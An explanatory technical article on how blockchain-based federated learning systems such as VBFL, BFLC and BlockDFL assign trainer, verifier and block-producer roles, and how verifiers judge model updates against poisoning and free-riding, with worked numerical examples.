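# Blockchain-based verification of federated learning updates: who checks, who votes and how a block is approved

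## Federated learning, blockchains and what there is to verify

Federated learning lets many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data to itself. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting parameters (the numbers that make up the model), which a central server merges. Google researchers developed the method for data such as what people type on their phones, which is useful for training but very private.

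A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, each holding a copy, with fixed rules for deciding which entries come next. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed combining federated learning with blockchains so that participants no longer depend on one server. In these designs, some participants serve as verifying workers, who check other participants' contributions and vote on which ones count. A blockchain is a well-tested way to keep a common record, but by itself it does very little to ensure the quality of what people put in it.

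### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the participants, who become the trainers for that round, and sends them the current global model. Each trainer improves the model on its own examples by gradient descent, which means nudging every parameter, over and over, in the direction that lowers the error. It then sends its new parameters back, and the server averages them, giving more weight to trainers with more data:

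w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that trainer k sends back, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, n is the total number of examples across all trainers, and w is the new global model.

Take a model with a single parameter, which currently stands at 0.50, and three trainers:

| Trainer | Examples | Weight | Parameter sent back | Change from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
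| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The new global model is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.64, whereas a plain average would give 0.57. The trainers could instead send their changes, which combine to +0.14 and give the same 0.64. The word "update" covers both forms. A real system repeats this sum for every model parameter, and one fairly small image classifier in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 parameters.

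Averaging models works well only if they all start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate small datasets and then averaged each pair. When the two models had started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When they had started from the same ones, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. The method therefore requires participants to agree on the current global model, even if they trust each other.

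Trainer A's update lowers the parameter while B's and C's raise it, but this isn't necessarily suspicious. Researchers call data IID when every participant's examples follow the same distribution, and non-IID when the distributions differ. Federated data are usually non-IID because people and hospitals differ, and this alone makes honest updates disagree.

### Where the server and the trainers can fail

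The server chooses the trainers, hands out the model, collects and combines the updates, and publishes the result. If it crashes, training stops, which Wang and Hu (2021), in *Blockchain-based Federated Learning*, count as the method's single point of failure. If it cheats, the trainers may never find out, because each sees only its own update and the published model. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, write that a dishonest server can publish a result that does not match the updates it received, tamper with the scores it uses to screen them, or drop, re-weight and replace individual updates. If the server in the example leaves out C, the result is 0.55 instead of 0.64, which is still a plausible average. The motive need not be malicious, since, as *VFL* (2020) points out, a server may skip part of the work just to save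 computing costs.

The trainers are a problem of their own, because the server cannot see their data. It cannot even check the weights. If A claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, A's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the new model comes out at 0.42. Mostly, though, the literature worries about what is in the update itself. Six kinds of bad update come up again and again:

- Gaussian noise. The attacker adds random numbers from a bell curve to an honest update, or sends nothing but random numbers.
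- Sign flipping. The attacker computes an honest update and sends it multiplied by a negative number, so that the model moves in the direction that increases the error.
- LIE, short for "A Little Is Enough". The attacker estimates the mean and the spread of the honest updates, parameter by parameter, and submits values shifted from the mean by an amount that still looks normal.
- Min-Max. The attacker pushes the average honest update in a harmful direction, as far as possible, while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
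- Fang. The attacker knows or guesses the server's rule for combining updates, and searches for the largest push in the wrong direction that the rule will still accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) introduced the attack, which substantially raised error rates under four combination rules whose designers had claimed robustness.
- Free-riding. The participant does no training and submits something copied or made up, to collect the model or a reward.

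Noise and sign flipping are crude attacks, and rules that discount outliers handle both fairly well, according to *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. Crafted updates are much harder to handle. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which introduced the LIE attack, gives the example of an attacker who controls 24 of 50 trainers. The attacker can still set the median without a majority, because the malicious value becomes the median if only two honest trainers' values lie farther out. Baruch and colleagues put the shift that achieves this at 1.75 standard deviations. In their experiments, corrupting 20% of trainers was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. They assumed IID data. Non-IID data probably make defence harder, because honest updates vary more and malicious ones are easier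 to hide among them.

### Blocks, votes and final blocks

*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains blockchains as a combination of older tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same string. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for an update. The classifier with 1.66 million parameters takes up about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, while its hash takes up 32 bytes. Publishing the hash before showing the file also binds the author to that file, which cryptographers call a commitment.

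Another tool is the digital signature. Each participant has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which everybody can see. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The signature ties the message to the key but does not show who holds the key, and one person can hold many keys.

A block is a batch of signed entries with a header that contains the hash of the previous block's header. Editing an old entry changes that block's hash, which then no longer matches the one in the next block, so anyone with a copy of the chain can detect the change. Many chains also store programs, called smart contracts, which the computers in the network each run for themselves. Because all of them must reach the same output, a smart contract can use only data that somebody passes in. It is therefore well suited to averaging three updates,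 but not to testing an update on a hospital's private records, unless the hospital is willing to publish them.

A participant has to assemble the next block, and the others have to accept it. On a permissioned chain, only admitted, identified members can take part. On a permissionless chain anyone can, so one person could pose as thousands. The procedures for agreeing on the next block fall into a few families.

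Under proof of work, block producers compete to solve a puzzle, typically finding a number that gives the block's header a hash below some target. Yaga and colleagues needed 10.7 million guesses, which took 54 seconds on an old machine, to solve a toy version, while checking the answer takes a single hash. Fake identities don't improve a producer's chances because only computing power counts, but proof of work uses a great deal of electricity.

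Under proof of stake, participants lock up tokens as a deposit, and the protocol picks block producers in proportion to their deposits, so someone with 42% of the stake produces about 42% of the blocks. This is meant to work because people with money in the system want it to succeed. Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, object that in federated learning a participant with a large stake and poor data could dominate.

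In Byzantine-fault-tolerant voting, a known group of participants exchanges votes on a proposed block, usually over several rounds, and approves it when the votes reach a quorum. A "Byzantine" member is one that may do anything, through malice or malfunction, and the procedure still works if the share of such members stays below a limit. In the common form, the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size, which is a reason to keep the group small.

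Sometimes two producers publish different blocks at about the same time, and the chain forks. Most networks then keep whichever branch grows longer, and entries that appear only in the abandoned block go back into the queue. A new block on such a chain is never certain to stay, but it becomes less likely to disappear as more blocks follow it, so users wait for several more before they rely on it. Voting systems can offer strict finality, meaning that an approved block stays approved. A fork in a payment network mostly causes a delay, but in federated learning it could leave two groups of trainers working from different global models, where averaging breaks down.

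A permanent public record also fits poorly with the original idea of federated learning. McMahan and colleagues wanted updates to be short-lived and saw no reason to keep them once the server had applied them. They also noted that a raw update to a simple text model can reveal exactly which words a person typed. Putting only a hash of the update on the chain avoids most of this problem, but the update itself must then be stored elsewhere, and anyone who wants to check it has to obtain it.

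### Four things "verified" can mean

The nodes of a payment network can fully check a transfer, because the signature shows that the payer approved it and the ledger shows whether the payer has the coins. They cannot check the quality of a model update in the same way, because it depends on data that are not on the chain. Yaga and colleagues describe the general problem that a chain can record what a person or a sensor reports but cannot show whether the report is true. Surveys of the field do not always distinguish between recording an update and judging its quality. Wang and Hu, for example, list among the merits of a blockchain that its verification mechanism filters out unreliable updates before anyone combines them. A designer can build such a filter, but it is an extra test that the hashes and signatures do not provide.

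So when a paper describes an update as "verified", it may be making any of four claims:

- nobody has altered the record;
- whoever combined the updates did so correctly;
- the trainer really performed the training;
- the update improves the global model.

Blockchains protect the record well, but not perfectly. Yaga and colleagues prefer "tamper evident and tamper resistant" to "immutable". The consortium that runs a permissioned chain can agree to replace blocks, and in 2016 the users of Ethereum, a large public chain, adopted a new version of the ledger that returned $50 million to the victims of a theft.

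Nodes can also check that the updates were combined correctly, since averaging is a fixed calculation. Every node can redo it in a smart contract, or one party can do it and attach a zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that a computation was right which does not reveal its private inputs. In the medical system that *zkFL-Health* (2025) proposes, the aggregator proves that it combined the hospitals' committed updates correctly, and a permissioned chain checks the proof. The paper concludes that all accepted changes to the model are "provably correct". This is true of the arithmetic, but the proof would still pass if one of the updates were poisoned.

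Lesaignoux and colleagues go further and have the server also prove which updates resembled the rest closely enough to count, and that it averaged only those. Under the poisoning attacks they tried, the average loss of accuracy stayed below 4%, and proofs took minutes at the scale they tested. This stops the server from cheating in the screening, but how many bad updates the screening catches still has to be measured by experiment.

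Proving that the training took place is harder. In *SoK*, a review of verifiable federated learning among organisations, Korneev and Ramon (2024) require that chosen parties be able to verify that all participants performed their tasks without deviation. They exclude defences that only look for outliers, because an unusual update can be valid. A proof of training does not catch the cheats they call forgers, who follow the protocol exactly but on made-up data.

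What a proof covers also matters. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) describes a free-rider who re-posts old parameters with a tiny change. The system's basic proof covers the correctness of the model's outputs, so the recycled model passes and earns the reward. The remedy is to require two further proofs, that the parameters moved by a meaningful amount and that the model's internal representations changed. These make free-riding harder, but they still don't seem to prove that any training took place.

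Most participants care about whether an update improves the model, and the answer depends on whose data the test uses. In the example, A's update might look harmful on C's data but be right for A's patients. A good score also does not rule out a hidden fault. Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses, without hurting accuracy on the normal task. A free-rider who copies a good update will also pass a quality test without training anything.

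The example of the three trainers shows how much these claims differ. Suppose the value that best fits everyone's combined data is 0.65, so an honest round, ending at 0.64, would get very close. C computes an honest change of +0.20 but sends −0.60 instead, signs the update and publishes its hash. A voting committee checks that the signature is valid, that the file matches its hash and that the format is right, and approves the block unanimously. A smart contract combines the three changes, 0.1 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × (−0.60) = −0.34, and the new global model is 0.16. Nobody has altered the record, the arithmetic is right and every node holds the same model, but that model is now 0.49 away from the best value, compared with 0.15 before the round.

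A proof tying C's update to an actual training run would have stopped this attack, because C did not send the numbers its training produced. But C could instead swap the labels on its own examples, train on them exactly as the protocol requires, and submit the result. Checks of the record, the combination and the training would then all pass, and the model would still get worse.

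## The roles in one round, from trained update to block

Without a central server, the participants have to collect, check and combine the updates themselves, and they need a rule for who does what. In *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*, Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) proposed a system called VBFL. At the start of each round, every device becomes a trainer, a verifying worker or a block producer, and its role may change in the next round.

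The same role name can mean different things in different designs. Chen and colleagues call the three roles in VBFL worker, validator and miner. A VBFL worker trains a model, whereas a worker in *TrustDFL* is a chain node that checks other people's submissions and does no training. VBFL's validators vote on models, while validators on chains such as Ethereum vote on blocks. VBFL's miners do not solve proof-of-work puzzles.

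### One round of VBFL

Each trainer trains the previous round's global model on its own data. It puts its new parameters and expected reward in a message, signs the message with its private key and sends it to a randomly chosen verifying worker. The expected reward is the number of passes over the data, times the number of training examples, times a unit reward. The trainer calculates this reward itself, and no other device can see its data to check the number of examples.

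Each verifying worker forwards the messages it receives to all the others, so they all have every update. It checks the signature on each update and discards the message if the signature is wrong. Otherwise, it tests the update on its own data and votes Positive or Negative on its quality. VBFL pays one unit for a signature check and one for a vote.

The verifying worker then signs a second message for each update and sends it to a block producer. The block producers share these messages among themselves, check the signatures and add up the votes. Each producer puts the results into its own candidate block.

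| Item | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's message | Trainer | New parameters; expected reward |
| Verifying worker's message, one per update | Verifying worker | The trainer's whole message; the vote; rewards for the signature check and the vote |
| Candidate block | Block producer | The updates; the vote count for each; the expected rewards |

Each block producer hashes its block, signs the hash and sends the block to the other producers. The producers all keep the block from the one with the most stake, which in VBFL means accumulated rewards. The trainers and verifying workers then download that block.

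Each device computes the new global model itself, because the block does not contain one. The device combines the updates that have at least as many Positive votes as Negative ones, so a tied update is included. All devices do the same calculation on the same block, so none has to trust another with the averaging. However, every device must download every update, including the rejected ones.

VBFL sends and stores a lot of data. Chen and colleagues ran 20 devices, with 12 trainers, 5 verifying workers and 3 block producers in each round, and used the classifier with 1.66 million parameters from McMahan and colleagues' experiments. *A Trustworthy AIoT-enabled Localization System via Federated Learning and Blockchain* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reuses VBFL's roles to locate people indoors from WiFi signals, and points out that each block producer receives one message per trainer per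 verifying worker. In Chen and colleagues' setup, that is 60 messages, each containing a 6.7-megabyte model, or about 400 megabytes per producer per round. Each block is about 80 megabytes, so a chain of 100 rounds takes up 8 gigabytes. According to the README of the *VBFL* code, updates stored in the blocks can fill up a graphics card's memory. The workaround deletes the contents of the last block, after which a device can no longer rebuild its model from the chain.

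Chen and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that every signature was valid, and the sample command in the README switches signature checking off to save time. Their results are therefore evidence about the votes and the choice of block producer, but not about how the system copes with forged messages.

### The example with two updates

Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two trainers (here T1 and T2), three verifying workers (V1 to V3) and two block producers (P1 and P2).

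T1 and T2 each send a signed update to one verifying worker. After sharing, V1, V2 and V3 all hold both updates, and they vote as follows:

| Update | V1 | V2 | V3 | Positive | Negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From T1 | Positive | Negative | Positive | 2 | 1 | Accepted |
| From T2 | Negative | Negative | Negative | 0 | 3 | Rejected |

Three verifying workers each vote on two updates, producing six signed votes. The producers P1 and P2 share these votes and reach the same count, so their candidate blocks differ only in the signature. All the devices accept P2's block because P2 has more stake. P1's block would have worked equally well here, but the choice matters when some messages reach only one producer in time or when a producer writes forged votes into its block.

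Each device then combines the accepted updates. Only T1's was accepted, so its parameters become the new global model. T2 earns nothing and is flagged as potentially malicious. In the experiments, a trainer flagged six rounds in a row was blacklisted, and the other devices then refused all its messages.

V2 voted against an update that V1 and V3 approved. V2 might be dishonest, or it might just have different data. Either way, it earns the same four units as the other two, for two signature checks and two votes, because VBFL pays for voting whether or not the vote agrees with the majority.

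### Why the roles change every round

If the same devices always produced blocks, the one with the most stake would win every time, and an attacker who took control of it would control every later block. Chen and colleagues reassign the roles partly to prevent this and partly to make a malicious device less likely to produce blocks several rounds in a row. They also want every device's data to reach the model eventually, which cannot happen if some devices only ever verify.

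*BlockDFL* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2022) adds bribery to the list of reasons. An attacker who knows the verifying workers a month ahead has a month to bribe them. If the roles are revealed only when the previous block is published, the attacker has very little time.

In VBFL's experiments the researchers assigned the roles themselves, and the paper does not explain how devices that trust nobody would agree on a random draw. BlockDFL uses the chain to assign roles, following a method from *Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018). All possible hashes are laid out in a circle, and each participant owns a stretch in proportion to its stake. The participant whose stretch contains the last block's hash gets the first special role. Hashing that hash again picks the next participant, and so on until the special roles are full. Everyone else trains. All participants have the same last block,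 so they all compute the same list. As a side effect, participants with more stake, who should be the most reliable, train somewhat less often.

Rotation also has a drawback, because it gives attackers a turn at verifying. If 3 of 20 devices are malicious and the five verifying workers are drawn at random, all three will be among the five in about one round in 114. They then have a majority and can vote down every honest update.

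### What a round loses when a device verifies

In VBFL, a device that verifies trains for one pass on its own data and compares the updates with the result. It does not submit that result, so it adds nothing to that round's model. With 12 trainers out of 20 devices, 40% of the devices and 40% of the data do not contribute to each round's model.

In the earlier example with trainers A, B and C, if C verified instead of training, the new global model would be the same as when the dishonest server left out C's update.

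The loss from devices sitting out training seems small over many rounds. With no attackers, VBFL was almost as accurate as ordinary federated learning with all 20 devices training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to rotating the roles. This is plausible because, if roles are drawn at random, a device has only about a 1% chance of missing five rounds of training in a row. But digit recognition is an easy test, and it is unclear how much the devices' data differed. The paper describes a random, equal split, but the README's command for one of the runs selects a non-IID split. If a single hospital held all the cases of some disease, its absence would probably matter more.

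In a somewhat harder test, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, simulated 900 devices with uneven collections of handwritten characters and kept a committee out of training in each round to verify updates. Without attackers, their system, BFLC, reached about 90% accuracy, 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below ordinary federated learning. That gap also includes any effect of the committee's screening, so it isn't known how much accuracy was lost from having fewer trainers alone.

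A device that verifies may also lose income. In VBFL's experiments, a trainer with an accepted update earned 15,000 units (five passes over 3,000 images), a verifying worker at most 24 and a block producer 60. Chen and colleagues regard verifying as an obligation and want stake to measure contributions to training. However, a device that always had to verify would never build up much stake. Wang and colleagues changed the formula so that a verifying worker's pay also grows with the size of its dataset. With their settings, a verifying worker earns 12 units per example and a trainer earns 10.

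A device can also do two jobs at once, as long as it doesn't check its own work. *FLoBC* (2021) lets a device verify updates for one model while it trains another, but not do both for the same model. Biscotti lets a participant hold several roles in a round, but nobody may both verify updates and combine them.

### Other ways to divide the work

*A Systematic Survey of Blockchained Federated Learning* (2021) calls a design "fully coupled" if the devices that train also verify and combine the updates, and "flexibly coupled" if separate block producers verify and combine them. VBFL uses the same devices for every role but gives each device only one role per round, and other designs divide the roles in other ways.

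BFLC runs on a permissioned chain and has only two roles, trainers and a committee that does everything else. Committee members score each update on their own data, and the update's final score is the median. The committee then writes the qualified updates to the chain and combines them. With 54 trainers and 36 committee members, this takes 54 × 36 = 1,944 tests per round, compared with 90 × 90 = 8,100 if all 90 participants trained and each checked every update.

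Each accepted update gets its own block, with the round number, the update, the uploader's address and the score. Once there are enough accepted updates, the committee combines them, and the new global model goes in another block. If a round takes ten updates, the global models are in blocks 0, 11, 22 and so on, so a newcomer can find the latest one quickly. The accepted updates stay on the chain, so anyone can redo the average. But rejected updates are never put on the chain, so an outsider cannot later check whether the committee turned down a good one. VBFL's blocks include the rejected updates and the votes on them.

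A BFLC committee serves for one round and is replaced by members chosen from the trainers whose updates it accepted. Li and colleagues compare this to k-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once to test a model trained on the rest. The comparison is loose because the new members' data was used to train the global model only one round earlier.

BlockDFL splits the committee's work between several aggregators and a group of verifiers. Each aggregator tests the updates it receives, chooses some and combines them into a proposed global update. The verifiers then compare the proposals and vote for one. Qin and colleagues note that existing systems mainly screened individual updates and ignored the possibility that the combined update might be poisoned.

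The winning block holds the hash of the previous block, the approved global update with the names of its aggregator and trainers, the signed votes, the changes in stake, and the block creator's identity and signature. Because the chain doesn't store the individual updates, the block's size hardly depends on the number of trainers, but nobody can recompute the average from the chain alone.

*TrustChain* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) addresses the same weakness in systems where one participant combines the updates. That participant may have a good record and turn malicious after its selection, so *TrustChain* scores candidates on past behaviour before selection and audits the chosen one afterwards.

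**Auditors who record only reputations.** *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (Zhang, Hua and Qian, 2023) describes BDFL, a system with no single global model. Each participant trains a model, swaps models with a few neighbours and combines theirs with its own. It looks up the neighbours' reputations on the chain and ignores those with low ones. If it doubts a remaining model, it can ask a group of auditors to test the model on a public dataset. At least two-thirds of the auditors must sign a result or a change of reputation before it goes on the chain.

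Suppose a participant has three neighbours. One has a low reputation, so the participant rejects its model without testing it. The auditors test the other two models and find that one performs far worse than recent models, so the neighbour that sent it loses half of its reputation. The participant then averages its own model with the remaining one, giving more weight to the model whose author has the higher reputation.

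The BDFL chain stays small because it stores no updates. Everyone agrees on who has behaved well, but two honest participants can hold different models at the same time in normal operation. The auditors do not train, so they collect test samples from the participants. The samples have noise added for privacy, but sharing them still gives up a little of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

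**Chain nodes that check proofs.** *TrustDFL* replaces the vote with a proof check. A trainer uploads its parameters to IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hash, then sends the chain the hash and a zero-knowledge proof that it did the training correctly. The chain nodes, called "workers", check the signature and verify the proof through a smart contract. They need no data of their own, and honest nodes cannot disagree about the result as V1 and V2 did. Aggregators then fetch the files, combine them and submit a proof that they did so correctly. Several aggregators may do this, and the first valid result becomes the next global model. Nobody checks whether an update improves the model, so a trainer with swapped labels would pass.

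**Roles by device.** Bouras, Heraguemi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing security and performance in blockchain-enhanced federated learning through participant selection*, replace the lottery with two scores from 0 to 10, one for hardware (such as battery, memory and processor) and one for security (such as encryption and firewall). Devices with powerful hardware train, whatever their security score. Devices with good security produce blocks if their hardware is mid-range and verify if it is weak. The system excludes devices that are weak in both, and the rest train.

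In a simulation with 100 participants, about 20% of them malicious, assigning roles this way reached 87% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 10–17% without it. The result can hold outside the simulation only if attackers tend to have poor devices or poor security, and a serious attacker could easily have a good device and good security. The scheme also loses much of the benefit of rotating roles. Hardware changes slowly, so a weak but secure device could verify round after round while its data never reached the model.

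Three designs from 2026 vary just as much. *TITAN-FedAnil+*, meant for groups of companies, has separate learners, "high-trust" verifying workers who compare the updates, and block producers who solve a proof-of-work puzzle. *DICE* has a requester who sets the task, workers who train, and validators who must reveal their full results, which a procedure on the chain checks before it rewards or penalises anyone. *AuditFL* moves the most work off the chain, where training, scoring and combining all follow rules that the coordinator fixed at the start. A trainer locks a deposit and gets a ticket, uploads its update to outside storage, and ties the ticket to the update's identifier. The ledger records the new model's identifier, the tickets that counted, the scores and the refunds.

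| Design | Who trains | Who checks updates | Who combines them | Who writes the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBFL, Chen and colleagues | Devices with the trainer role that round | Verifying workers, by vote | Every device, for itself | Block producers; the one with most stake wins |
| BFLC, Li and colleagues | Everyone active outside the committee | Committee, by median score | Committee | Committee |
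| BlockDFL, Qin and colleagues | Everyone without a special role | Aggregators test updates; verifying workers vote on the combined result | Aggregators, in competition | Verifying workers |
| BDFL, Zhang, Hua and Qian | Every participant | Auditors, on request | Every participant, from its neighbours' models | Auditors, reputations only |
| *TrustDFL* | Trainers | Chain nodes ("workers"), by checking proofs | Aggregators; the first valid result counts | Chain nodes |
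| Role scores, Bouras and colleagues | Powerful devices and most others | Weak devices with good security | Middling devices with good security | The same middling devices |

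## How a verifying worker judges an update

A verifying worker has the update, the current global model and some data of its own, but not the data that produced the update, so it has to judge the training indirectly. Some tests need only the trainer's claims about its work. Others need test data, a short training run, or other trainers' updates for comparison.

### Checking the trainer's claims

The cheapest test comes from BlockFL, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*. BlockFL pays each trainer in proportion to the number of examples it trained on, so trainers have a reason to exaggerate. Trainer A did this in the earlier example when it claimed 9,100 examples instead of 100. The block producers, who also do the verifying in BlockFL, compare the claimed number with the time the trainer's device spent computing. In the paper's model,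 this time is

T = δ · N / f

where N is the number of examples, δ is the size of one example and f is the speed of the processor. If A's device gets through 100 examples per second, A should need one second for its real data and 91 seconds for the data it claims to have. A claim of 9,100 examples in one second is therefore false.

But the trainer also reports the computing time, so A could falsely report 91 seconds. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues rely on Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which run a program in a protected part of the processor where the device's owner is not supposed to be able to interfere. Even if the reported time is accurate, the test only measures how long a device was busy. A could go over its 100 examples 91 times, or train on random numbers, and still pass. The block producers also have a conflict of interest, because a producer's reward grows with the number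 of examples its trainers claim.

Later systems still rely on such claims. In LBFL, a committee votes on the updates and a single producer writes the block. A trainer's score depends partly on how well its model performs after committee members retrain it for one epoch (one pass over their data). The rest of the score depends on how much data the trainer has and how many epochs it trained for. Abed, Sabar and colleagues (2026) object in *PoCQ* that data volume and epochs are hard to verify.

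### Accuracy on the verifying worker's own data

A more direct test is to run the trainer's model on examples with known answers and count how many it gets right. BFLC's committee does this and takes the median of its members' scores. Suppose five members score an update at 0.88, 0.90, 0.86, 0.12 and 0.89. The median is 0.88, while the mean would be 0.73. The fourth member may be lying or may have data that the model handles badly, but either way its score barely affects the median.

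Li and colleagues don't say what score an update needs to get onto the chain. Chen and colleagues gave the lack of detail on validation as their reason for not comparing VBFL with BFLC.

*Latency Analysis of Consortium Blockchained Federated Learning* (Ren and Yan, 2021) describes a system for groups of companies in which every company keeps T test examples. If a model gets n of them right, its accuracy is e = n / T, and the company accepts the update if e is at least e₀, a threshold chosen in advance. With 200 test examples and a threshold of 0.8, a model needs at least 160 correct answers.

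A fixed accuracy threshold works poorly because models improve during training. A new model that has to tell ten classes apart starts at an accuracy of about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject every honest update in the first rounds. A threshold of 0.15 would let the first rounds through, but it would also accept a badly damaged update later, when the global model is at 0.9. Ren and Yan write that, with their test, the ledger can record only models trained on truthful data. That claim is too strong, because a trainer who swaps a few labels could easily stay above the threshold. Their results are about delays, so they don't show how many bad updates the test catches.

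Small test sets make accuracy scores noisy. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on T examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / T). For p = 0.8 and T = 200, that is about 2.8 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy equals the threshold would fail about half the time, so two honest verifying workers with the same kind of data could easily vote differently on it.

### VBFL's comparison with a model of its own

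VBFL avoids a fixed threshold by comparing the update with another model from the same round. Chen and colleagues first compared it with the global model the trainer had started from. They assumed that honest training would improve that model or at worst slightly reduce its accuracy, while a distorted update would be much worse. Each verifying worker measured the accuracy of both models on its test data and voted Negative if the update's was lower by more than some threshold.

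In a network of 20 devices, three malicious ones trained normally and then added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to their parameters. Chen and colleagues tried thresholds for the drop in accuracy such as 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, but none separated the malicious trainers from the others. The drops tended to grow over time for both honest and malicious trainers.

To find out why, they ran ordinary federated learning three times with 20 honest devices and plotted each device's accuracy after every epoch. Accuracy peaked when the devices averaged their models, fell sharply in the first epoch of local training, and recovered at the next averaging. This is probably because a device training alone fits the model to its own data and loses some of what the model had learned from everyone else. So an honest update is normally worse than the global model it came from, and the first test counted that against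 the trainer.

The second test gives the verifying worker the same handicap. It trains the global model on its own data for one epoch and measures the accuracy of the result. Then it calculates

vad = (accuracy of its own one-epoch model) − (accuracy of the trainer's model)

with both accuracies measured on its own test data. If vad is above 0.08, it votes Negative.

Suppose the global model scores 0.95, an honest update 0.80 and a poisoned one 0.70. Under the first test, the drops from the global model's score are 0.15 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects both updates. Now suppose the verifying worker's own model, trained for one epoch, scores 0.81. Measured from that score, the values of vad are 0.01 and 0.11, so with the same threshold the honest update passes and the poisoned one fails.

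Chen and colleagues chose the 0.08 threshold from their experiment's own logs. They ran the new test for 30 rounds, plotted vad for every pair of trainer and verifying worker, and saw that most of the malicious trainers' points were above 0.08. They concede that verifying workers could not do this in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which trainers are malicious. They suggest that a device could instead learn a threshold from the rounds in which it was a trainer, using the change in its own accuracy between the first and last epochs. They left this for future work, and the *VBFL* code keeps the threshold at 0.08 in every round.

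The main experiment then used the same attack and the same numbers of devices and attackers as the runs used to set the threshold. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, VBFL reached 87% accuracy with 3 of 20 devices malicious, while undefended federated learning stayed at about 12%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was almost the same in another run, where the malicious devices also flipped their votes whenever they were verifying workers. These results show that the test can work with a well-chosen threshold, but not that a verifying worker could find one.

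The 87% is also about 10 points below the run without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the model never properly learning the data on the three malicious devices, which made up 15% of the training set. The paper and the code differ on how the data were split. With a random split, this explanation is hard to believe, since the other 51,000 images should be enough to learn to recognise digits. It is more plausible with a non-IID split, because the malicious devices may have held a large share of the examples of some digits. Noisy updates that the vote accepted, or honest ones that it rejected, could also explain the gap.

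The test probably looked better than it would in practice because every device used the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images. The scores therefore had little noise, and all verifying workers used the same data, whereas a real verifying worker would have only its own.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the verifying worker's one-epoch model. If that model scores only 17%, any update that scores 9% or more passes, even though random guessing among ten digits scores 10%.

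The VBFL paper's definition of vad and its voting algorithm make clear that each verifying worker trains one model of its own and only tests the trainers' models. With 12 trainers and 5 verifying workers, this adds 5 epochs of training per round, compared with 60 if each verifying worker retrained every update. Abed and colleagues instead describe each verifying worker as retraining every update it receives, which would explain why VBFL is slow. The introduction to the VBFL paper can be read this way, because it says that malicious models lose accuracy after extra training.

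In the current version of *PoCQ*, VBFL fails to detect Gaussian noise under IID data. *PoCQ* explains this by having verifying workers retrain the noisy model, which doesn't apply to VBFL as Chen and colleagues defined it. In an earlier version of *PoCQ*, VBFL caught every trainer that added noise, although slowly. The scores that *PoCQ* gives VBFL are therefore weak evidence about the original design.

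### Comparing the updates with each other

Nobody else can repeat a test that a verifying worker runs on private data. This is a drawback on a blockchain, because if two verifying workers disagree, a third cannot tell which was right. Tests that only compare the updates with each other avoid this problem, since anyone with the same updates gets the same answer.

The best-known methods of this kind are robust aggregation rules, which replace the average. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If there are n updates and up to f of them may be malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest sum.

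Suppose four honest trainers change a parameter by −0.10, +0.10, +0.15 and +0.20, and an attacker changes it by −5.00. The honest trainers' changes average about +0.09.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Sum of all five, divided by 5 | −0.93 |
| Median | Middle of the five values | +0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops −5.00 and +0.20, averages the rest | +0.05 |
| Krum, f = 1 | Smallest distance to two neighbours: 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 | +0.15 |

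All three robust rules stop the attacker, but they also discard honest updates. The trimmed mean drops the honest +0.20, and Krum drops three honest updates. The trainer with −0.10 may be the only one with data on a certain kind of patient, but under Krum it would have no influence on the model unless the other trainers' updates moved closer to its own.

Li and colleagues compared BFLC's committee with the coordinate-wise median. Malicious devices sent random noise, and those that got onto the committee gave each other's updates scores of 90% to 100%. With 90 active devices and a committee of 18, BFLC withstood a much larger share of malicious devices than the median did. This makes sense because the median depends on a majority of the updates being honest, while honest committee members can check each update against real examples. Random noise is also about the easiest attack for an accuracy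 test to detect.

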